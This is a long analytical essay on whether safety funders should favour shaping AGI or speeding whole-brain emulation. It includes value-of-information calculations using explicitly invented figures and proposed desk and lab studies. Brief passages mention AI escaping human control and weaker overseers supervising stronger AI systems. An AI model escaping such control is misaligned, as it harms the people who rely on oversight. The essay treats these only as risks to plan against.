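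In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back. Given Binder's estimate, computing power is now unlikely to be the last requirement to be met, at least for the first few copies at this level of detail. Existing data centres could hold them, while scanning and the functional model are decades away without AGI. Hardware would come last only if emulation turned out to need far more biological detail. For example, the hardware to track metabolites would take until about 2068 on the cautious trend, even with $1 billion.

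When the first emulation runs, there will probably be enough hardware to run more copies. Whether there are dozens or millions depends on how much the chip stock grows, how efficient the software is, and what else the chips could be used for. If AGI is already in use, each emulation would take up chips that could run more than a thousand AI copies. A moratorium on AI could leave many chips idle, and a tenth of the 2027 stock would run 500 emulations if governments allowed it.

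It also matters which of the other two inputs, scanning or the functional model, comes last. A scan needs thousands of microscopes and takes months, so rivals and governments would probably see it coming. The rules of a functional model could fit in a file, and a laboratory might find them suddenly or have them stolen. If researchers had already scanned several brains when the model arrived, they could start running several different people at once, whereas if scanning came last they would begin with copies of one person. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that money can rapidly expand scanning and computing but does less to produce understanding, so a late breakthrough in the functional model would bring a rush of investment into the other two.

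### Why cheaper chips do not settle the choice

Cheaper chips speed up de novo AI because its developers can use them immediately. They bring the first emulation forward only if hardware is the last input to become available. Suppose cheaper chips bring AGI forward by a year but don't change emulation's date. In the hypothetical race with AGI around 2033, emulation's chance of coming first falls from 1.8% to 1.4%. With AGI around 2050, it falls from 36% to 34%. If hardware were the last input for emulation and both technologies arrived a year earlier, the odds would not change.

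Chip design adds to AI's advantage. Manufacturers build their fastest circuits for the dense matrix multiplication that AI needs, while emulation mostly needs more memory and faster communication. An H100 can do roughly 15 times as many operations per second for AI as for brain simulation.

Cheaper hardware would also favor emulation in some ways. Emulations would be more numerous and more affordable, and so more useful if they arrived first. Cheaper molecular simulations might also help with the functional model. Binder estimates that one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. A thousandfold fall in the price of computing would close much of that gap, but would take about 19 years on the cautious trend. Tracing neurons in a brain scan would benefit less, since Binder estimates that the computing for a whole human brain would cost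 only $0.5 million to $5 million.

More emulations would not necessarily make the world safer, either. A large population could do more alignment research and monitor AI more closely, but it could also build AGI sooner or give one group the power Shulman described. A funder who wants emulation to come first might therefore prefer slower hardware until emulation arrives and faster hardware afterwards, but nobody can control hardware progress that way.

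Safety funders have almost no influence over how fast chips improve. A grant of $100 million is 0.05% of $200 billion, a conservative estimate of the industry's annual spending on AI. If progress rose in proportion to spending, the grant would make a year's hardware progress arrive about four hours sooner. The same money spent on renting chips would run one emulation for about three and a half months.

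They could have more effect on software and specialised machines. Engineers have spent a decade learning to train AI on thousands of chips, but most computational neuroscientists still use one chip or a small cluster. Intel's Hala Point, a machine whose chips compute only when spikes arrive, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of synapses in a human brain would take about 1,300 of these machines. Better simulation software would probably help emulation more than AI, and a small team could write it. But it would mainly increase the number of emulations that could run once someone had a scanned brain and a working functional model.

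## Which estimates are most worth improving

Nearly every number in this comparison is uncertain, and research could make many of them more precise. The estimates most worth improving are those that could change how a funder divides money between AGI and emulation. A better forecast of chip prices, for example, might not change that division.

Decision theorists measure how much an estimate is worth improving by the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. Ronald Howard set out the method in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The same reasoning has helped people plan espionage and look for asteroids. In *A Value for Information*, which the CIA later declassified, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or of Soviet interceptors. In *How cost effective are efforts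 to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry valued detection programmes by the expected gain from learning their results.

### How to calculate it

Let d be a use of the money, θ everything the funder is uncertain about, and G(d, θ) the resulting gain in basis points. The expected value of perfect information is:

EVPI = E[max_d G(d, θ)] − max_d E[G(d, θ)]

E means the average over everything that might be true, and max_d means choosing the best use. The formula compares a funder who learns the whole truth before choosing with one who has to choose now.

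Nobody learns everything at once, so it is more useful to value the answer to one question. If φ is a single uncertain quantity, such as the date of AGI, perfect information about it is worth:

EVPPI(φ) = E_φ[max_d E(G | φ)] − max_d E[G]

The funder learns φ, averages over everything still unknown, and then chooses. A real study gives only an imperfect result y, which might be wrong. Its value has the same form:

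EVSI = E_y[max_d E(G | y)] − max_d E[G]

None of these values can be negative, because a funder is free to ignore what she learns. They are all zero if the same use of the money is best whatever the answer is. So a study can greatly reduce uncertainty and still be worth nothing to this decision.

### A race that may be close

In the invented allocation model, emulation comes first with probability 0.02, which could be an average over two very different situations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the race is close. If it is close, emulation comes first with probability 0.20 and de novo AI with probability 0.72, and a unit spent on speeding emulation moves 0.02 of probability from de novo AI to emulation. If the race is lopsided instead, emulation never comes first, de novo AI does with probability 0.92, and speeding emulation moves no probability to it. In both cases, brain-inspired AI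 comes first with probability 0.08, and speeding emulation also moves 0.001 of probability to brain-inspired AI through spillover.

These numbers average out to the original ones. If the race is close, the gains from one unit are:

speeding emulation = 0.02 × 0.1075 − 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.00205, or 20.5 basis points

shaping AGI = 0.72 × 0.0005 = 0.00036, or 3.6 basis points

shaping emulation = 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0017, or 17 basis points

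If the race is lopsided, speeding does only harm, through spillover, and work on emulation's safety is never used.

| Use of one unit | Close race (10%) | Lopsided race (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping AGI | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Speeding emulation | 20.5 | −1.0 | 1.15 |
| Shaping emulation | 17.0 | 0 | 1.7 |

A funder who has to choose now should shape AGI and gain 4.5 basis points. One who knew which race she was in would speed emulation in a close race and shape AGI in a lopsided one. Knowing is therefore worth:

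0.1 × 20.5 + 0.9 × 4.6 − 4.5 = 6.19 − 4.5 = 1.69 basis points

All of that value comes from the close race, where she would gain 20.5 instead of 3.6. Nine times out of ten, the answer would not change her decision.

A real study is worth much less. Suppose researchers reach the right answer 80% of the time, whichever kind of race it is. The chance that they conclude the race is close is:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

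Most of those conclusions would be false alarms, because lopsided races are so much more likely to begin with. The chance that the race really is close has risen only to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. At those odds speeding emulation gains 5.6 basis points, shaping emulation 5.2 and shaping AGI 4.3. The funder should switch to speeding, which improves her expected result by 1.32. If the researchers conclude instead that the race is lopsided, she stays with AGI. The study is worth:

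0.26 × 1.32 = 0.34 basis points

A study that is right 80% of the time would provide only a fifth of the value of a perfect answer, and one that is right 90% of the time would be worth 1.02 basis points. Speeding emulation is better than shaping AGI only if the chance of a close race is above 25%. A study with less than about 75% accuracy would be worth nothing because its result could not raise the estimated chance that far.

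### Answers that matter only together

The safety of the second transition seemed crucial to the case for emulation. Suppose the risk in that transition, b, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, which averages to the model's 0.15. The total risk if emulation comes first is then 0.0975 or 0.2875.

Learning b would not help a funder who knows nothing more about the race, because she would choose to shape AGI whether b is low or high. Shaping AGI would gain 4.5 basis points in both cases. Speeding emulation would gain 3.05 if b is low and lose 0.75 if it is high, while shaping emulation would gain 1.9 and 1.5 respectively.

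In a race known to be close, the same answer becomes valuable. Speeding emulation then gains 39.5 basis points if b is low but only 1.5 if it is high. Shaping emulation gains 19 or 15. She should speed emulation if b is low and shape it if b is high:

0.5 × 39.5 + 0.5 × 15 − 20.5 = 6.75 basis points

There is only a 10% chance of a close race, so being able to learn b afterwards adds 0.68 basis points. Learning b alone is worth nothing, but learning both whether the race is close and the value of b is worth about 2.37 basis points. It therefore makes sense to find out about the race before paying anyone to study the second transition.

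### How much of a budget to spend on finding out

Basis points measure how much an answer is worth, but not how much to spend on getting it. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, developed a way to price research into global catastrophic risks (GCRs) without pricing human lives. Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity, which made ordinary cost-benefit analysis almost useless. He instead looked for the research cost at which a funder would get the same risk reduction per dollar with the research as without it.

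Let R be the expected reduction in risk from the best available option and c its cost, before or after the research. The most a funder should pay is:

w = c_before × (R_after / R_before) − c_after

Every option in the allocation model costs one unit, so perfect information about the race would justify spending up to 0.38 units on research (6.19/4.5 − 1) for each unit then spent on reducing risk, or 27% of the whole budget. For the study with 80% accuracy, the limit is about 7% of the budget, or $700,000 for a funder with $10 million. These percentages are only a rough guide for large budgets because they assume that every unit gains as much as the first.

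Barrett adds that cheap research can be worth paying for if it reduces uncertainty enough, even if the best option stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with his derivation. Nobody can expect a study to raise the average estimate, because a sensible estimate would already include any expected rise. If the best option and its cost also stay the same, R_after equals R_before, so w is zero.

His worked example raises the same doubt. It compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, for $7.5 billion, with stockpiling a year's food for all of humanity, for $1.8 trillion. When he counted nuclear war as well as impacts from space, stockpiling had an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, and perfect information was worth $2 billion. When he left nuclear war out, the asteroid measure had a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective, yet the formula still put the value of perfect information at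 $400 million. Information that would change the choice once in a thousand cases can hardly be worth that much. The $2 billion figure has a better basis, though the same problem may inflate it.

The stockpiling example is more persuasive about which risks to include. Stockpiling looked better on average when nuclear war was counted and worse when it wasn't, so that choice mattered more than measuring any one risk precisely. The allocation model has a similar weakness because it gives no value to emulations that arrive after AGI. A funder who thinks they would be valuable should correct that before refining any other number.

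### Which quantities could change the choice

Barrett recommends starting with a broad, shallow model and rough ranges, then adding detail where the value of information is highest. For dividing effort between AGI and emulation, that means changing one estimate at a time and checking whether shaping AGI is still the best use of a unit of effort.

Several of the quantities matter through the chance that emulation comes first. With brain-inspired AI at 0.08, shaping emulation beats shaping AGI if:

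85 × p_E > 5 × (0.92 − p_E), or p_E > 5.1%

The table combines this threshold with the earlier calculation of arrival dates, in which AGI arrives around 2033 and emulation around 2055. The thresholds depend on the model's invented numbers, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the figures in them.

| Quantity | Range tried | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI | 2033 to 2050 | Later than about 2038 |
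| Chance of a ten-year halt before AGI | 5% to 50% | Above about 30% |
| Risk removed by a unit of AGI safety work | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Below 0.00019 |
| Date of emulation | Late 2040s to late 2090s | Before about 2050 |
| Risk if de novo AI comes first | 10% to 60% | Above about 47% |
| Risk of the second transition | 5% to 25% | Nowhere |
| Spillover to brain-inspired AI | None to very high | Nowhere |
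| Chips needed per emulation | 10,000 to 40,000 | Nowhere |

The date of AGI is the estimate most worth improving because serious forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. The Metaculus forecast of 2032 favours shaping AGI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 favours preparing for emulations. The two technologies' dates are probably correlated, which would move the threshold to about 2040, still between the forecasts.

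A halt changes the choice by delaying AGI. A ten-year halt would have to be fairly likely to outweigh the other futures, but an 8% chance of a twenty-year halt would be enough. The length of a halt therefore matters, as well as whether governments would agree to one.

The return on AGI safety work gets less attention than arrival dates, but it matters about as much. In the model, a unit of this work lowers the risk from de novo AI by 0.0005. If the true figure were below 0.00019, a little over a third of that, shaping emulation would be the better use of effort. No one has measured either return, and a guess of this kind could easily be off by a factor of three.

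The date of emulation matters less, because only Schons's optimistic date crosses the threshold, and that date is for a generic emulation. Moving the date from 2055 to 2064, the median in Sandberg's model, only strengthens the case for AGI safety.

The safety gap between the routes depends on the risk from de novo AI and the risk from the second transition. Even a harmless second transition would not make speeding emulation the best choice at average odds, but a very high risk from de novo AI would, if emulations were still much better at managing that risk. The threshold for de novo AI risk is 47% if the second transition carries a 15% risk and brain-inspired AI is ten points more dangerous than de novo AI. If the second transition always carried half the risk of de novo AI, the threshold would rise to about 62%. Some people in this debate expect risks that high, and for them, how well emulations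 would handle AI is worth studying now.

Improving the spillover estimate is a low priority for a funder who can choose any of the three uses, because even with no spillover, speeding emulation would gain less than half as much as shaping AGI. The estimate matters much more to a neuroscience funder deciding whether to support a project, since spillover can make speeding emulation harmful. It also matters to anyone choosing between a better microscope and a better theory of how neurons learn.

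Hardware estimates are the least worth improving. Cheaper chips changed emulation's chance of coming first by at most two percentage points, which was never enough to cross the threshold. Whether an emulation needs 10,000 chips or 40,000 affects how many emulations could run, but a funder can leave that question until there is an emulation ready to run.

### Changing the inputs to Binder's estimate

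Binder's estimate for emulation spending is the product of several guesses, so it is easy to see how much a change in each guess would change the estimate. His figures give 0.3 basis points per billion dollars for a $100 million programme.

| Input changed | Original value | New value | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.3 |
| Benefit if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | 3,000 | 0.9 |
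| Gain from the time saved | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Chance of a moratorium | 10% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Chance that emulations offer something unique | 10% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Months saved | 0.3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Whether any of these changes matters depends on what the funder compares the return with. Binder thought spending with a return of 1.5 might be worthwhile, so a funder with a fixed standard near that level could change her decision if she came to think a moratorium was as likely as not. A funder who could give the money to AGI safety instead needs to know the return there, which Binder's calculation doesn't include.

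Suppose that return is 10 basis points per billion dollars, an invented figure equivalent to $100 million removing one part in 3,000 of a 30% risk. No single change in the table would then be enough to favor emulation. Even certainty that a moratorium would hold would raise emulation's return only to 3 basis points per billion dollars, as would certainty that emulations offered something unique. If both were certain, the return would be 30, and emulation would be the better choice.

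Binder gives the two conditions a combined chance of 1%, so learning both answers is worth 0.01 × (30 − 10), or 0.2 basis points per billion dollars. By Barrett's method, a funder should spend at most about 2% of her budget on learning them. If AGI safety returned only 1 basis point per billion, the answer about the moratorium alone would be enough to change the choice, and it would be worth much more. A better estimate of what AGI safety money achieves would show which case applies.

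Revising the estimate of months saved changes the result most. A programme with an even chance of saving six months would save three on average, ten times Binder's figure. That would require much more progress on the functional model before AGI than he expects, but a laboratory could test whether such progress is possible, whereas it could not test the odds of a moratorium.

### Earlier attempts to separate the questions

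Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, who first compared emulation with AGI, also built a website for handling this kind of uncertainty, called The Uncertain Future. They presented it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009). The site asked users for separate probability distributions for such things as how long Moore's law (the steady improvement in computer chips) would continue, how much computing it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war or another disaster would interrupt progress. It then combined the answers into a forecast of when human-level AI might arrive.

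The site used a continuous-time Bayes net, which represents how each event changes the chance of others over time. Users could see experts' opinions beside each question and adopt them on subjects they knew little about. Once the site had combined all their answers, many users found that the future they considered most likely had less than half of their total probability. Two people who disagreed about AI could compare their inputs to find which belief divided them.

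Finding the estimates on which people differ would be useful in the debate over emulation. Someone who wants emulation first and someone who opposes it may agree about spillover and the sanity of copies but differ by twenty years on when they expect AGI. Arguing about anything else would then waste their time. They could use the 2009 tool to find this difference, but not to decide whether it should affect what they funded, because the tool produced forecasts and did not compare actions. Rayhawk and colleagues proposed adding decisions as a later extension.

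The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* included the question of what happens if a user gives something a probability of 5% when the real figure is one in a million. Comparing actions also helps with this worry. In the two-race model, that mistake about the chance of a close race would do no harm, because the funder would shape AGI at either figure. Confusing 20% with 30% would be a proportionally much smaller error, but it would lead her to the wrong choice.

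*How intelligible is intelligence* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) proposes another quantity to estimate, namely how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, and how far intelligence has to be a collection of special solutions. The paper's aim was to constrain forecasts of AI, but the answer also matters for spillover, which is most dangerous if the brain's learning ability comes from something simple. Spillover alone doesn't change the general funder's choice, though, so the question is less urgent for her than for someone running a neuroscience programme.

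### Studies that could report in time

The best studies to fund first are cheap and quick, and they estimate quantities near a threshold. The table uses Binder's rate of $200 an hour, or $400,000 a year, for people's time. The first three designs are illustrative, and the laboratory costs come from Binder and Schons.

| Question | Study | Cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | Ask 50 experts to spend 20 hours each dating specific abilities | $0.2 million | Months |
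| What AGI safety money achieves | Five researchers trace what past projects changed at AI companies | $2 million | One year |
| How much spillover to expect | Two researchers trace neuroscience findings into AI systems | $0.8 million | One year |
| How synapses change | 10,000 measurements on cultured neurons | $5 million | About one year |
| When emulation could arrive | Build an accurate model of a fly or fish brain | $100 million | Three to eight years |

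Another general survey about AGI would add little to existing forecasts. It would be more useful to ask the same people when AI will have the abilities that matter here, such as escaping human control or planning most of the experiments needed for emulation. This would show how much of the gap between 2032 and 2050 remains when everyone answers the same question. The answers would still be forecasts, so they might not be accurate enough to be useful.

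The odds of a moratorium are harder to study, but a safety funder can easily track them without spending money, by watching negotiations and how governments respond to accidents. She can wait for this evidence before paying for laboratories, as long as the work that has to start early is already under way.

A study of spillover could include confidential interviews in which AI developers say which findings they would use. It would still rely on the past record, which can't rule out a large discovery later. It would be most useful for comparing kinds of emulation research, because developers may find it easier to say whether they would rather have a wiring diagram or a learning rule than to estimate how many months either would save them.

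The pilot on cultured neurons could do most to change the estimate of months saved. Binder's lower figure for learning the synaptic rules, $100 million, depends on each type of neuron following its own rules regardless of its neighbours. Researchers have fitted detailed models of single signalling pathways to between 1,000 and 10,000 measurements, so a pilot with 10,000 measurements could cover perhaps one or two types of neuron. Researchers could derive the rules from one type alone, then check whether they held with other types present. If the rules failed, a funder would have good reason to expect a cost in the billions. If they held, that would be weaker evidence for the lower figure, because the neurons would be in a dish rather than a brain.

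Researchers are already gathering some evidence about emulation. In March 2025, the team that recorded the activity of a larval zebrafish's neurons published ZAPBench, a test of how well models predict that activity. Once the same fish's wiring diagram is finished, other teams could compare predictions made with and without the wiring, using data that Schons says have cost more than $10 million to collect. If the wiring improved predictions only a little, the plan to infer activity from scans of dead brains would look doubtful. Schons thinks a series of larger studies, probably costing tens of millions of dollars, could determine what data a mammal's brain would require.

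A model can predict neural activity without working as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that several different models can often fit the same passive recordings, and that the field has no standard way to evaluate an emulation. They want tests that also include behaviour in a body and responses when researchers stimulate or silence neurons. Agreeing on those tests before anyone spends $100 million on emulating a fly would make the result much easier to interpret.

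The fly or fish project would be the most direct test of whether emulation is possible, but it would not show when AGI will arrive, so even a clear success could not settle whether the race was close. It is also expensive. Even if it did reveal the kind of race with 80% accuracy, the 7% limit would justify it only for funders with a combined total of about $1.4 billion to redirect.

The project might also finish after AGI arrives. If it began now and AGI's date followed the curve around 2033, the chance of AGI arriving first would be about 14% for a three-year project and 72% for an eight-year one. This risk matters less than it seems to, because the result would change the funder's choice only in futures where AGI is slow to arrive, and in most of those there would be time to use it. Holding back money for AGI safety while waiting for the result would be a serious mistake, because that money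 would be needed at once if AGI came early.

The safety of the second transition is the hardest thing to investigate, because nobody can test emulated people. Researchers could use AI models today to check one reason for optimism, that weaker overseers control a stronger system better as the gap in ability narrows. However, one AI model supervising another is only a rough analogy for emulated people supervising AGI. AGI safety research also produces evidence about how dangerous de novo AI is, so funding it provides some information without a separate study.

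### Experiments that change what they measure

Building a working model of a fly's brain would bring emulation closer, whereas surveying experts would barely affect when it arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend studying small animals in great detail, both to learn which parts of the biology an emulation needs and to prepare for larger brains. For a funder who is unsure whether faster emulation would be good, that preparation could be either a benefit or a drawback.

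The allocation model can include the study's side effects. Suppose each unit spent on the 80%-accurate study also speeds emulation as much as a unit given for that purpose, which gains 1.15 basis points on average. The study would then be worth up to 9.3% of the funder's budget, compared with 7.1% for a study with no side effects. If it instead produced only spillover and lost 1 basis point per unit, the limit would fall to 5.9%. Side effects therefore change the amount worth spending by less than a third in either direction, as long as spillover is no worse than the model assumes. A funder who thinks spillover is much worse should refuse the study however informative it is.

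Other people's reactions are a larger complication. Information cannot hurt a single funder who is free to ignore it, but a published result also reaches investors and governments with different aims. Barrett notes that no single well-funded actor has reducing catastrophic risk as its main goal, and that many organisations with their own objectives make the important decisions. A faithful fly emulation might persuade a cautious donor to prepare laws for emulated people, and a company to spend billions on emulating a mouse brain. A pilot that found simple rules for how synapses change could have the same mixed effects, and AI developers could also use those rules.

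This is a reason to do the desk studies first. They cost little, reveal nothing about how the brain learns, and could show within a year whether there is a realistic chance of a close race or a long moratorium. If there isn't, no result from cultured neurons would change where the money should go, so the funder can skip the experiment. If there is, she could pay for the pilot after deciding who would see the results.
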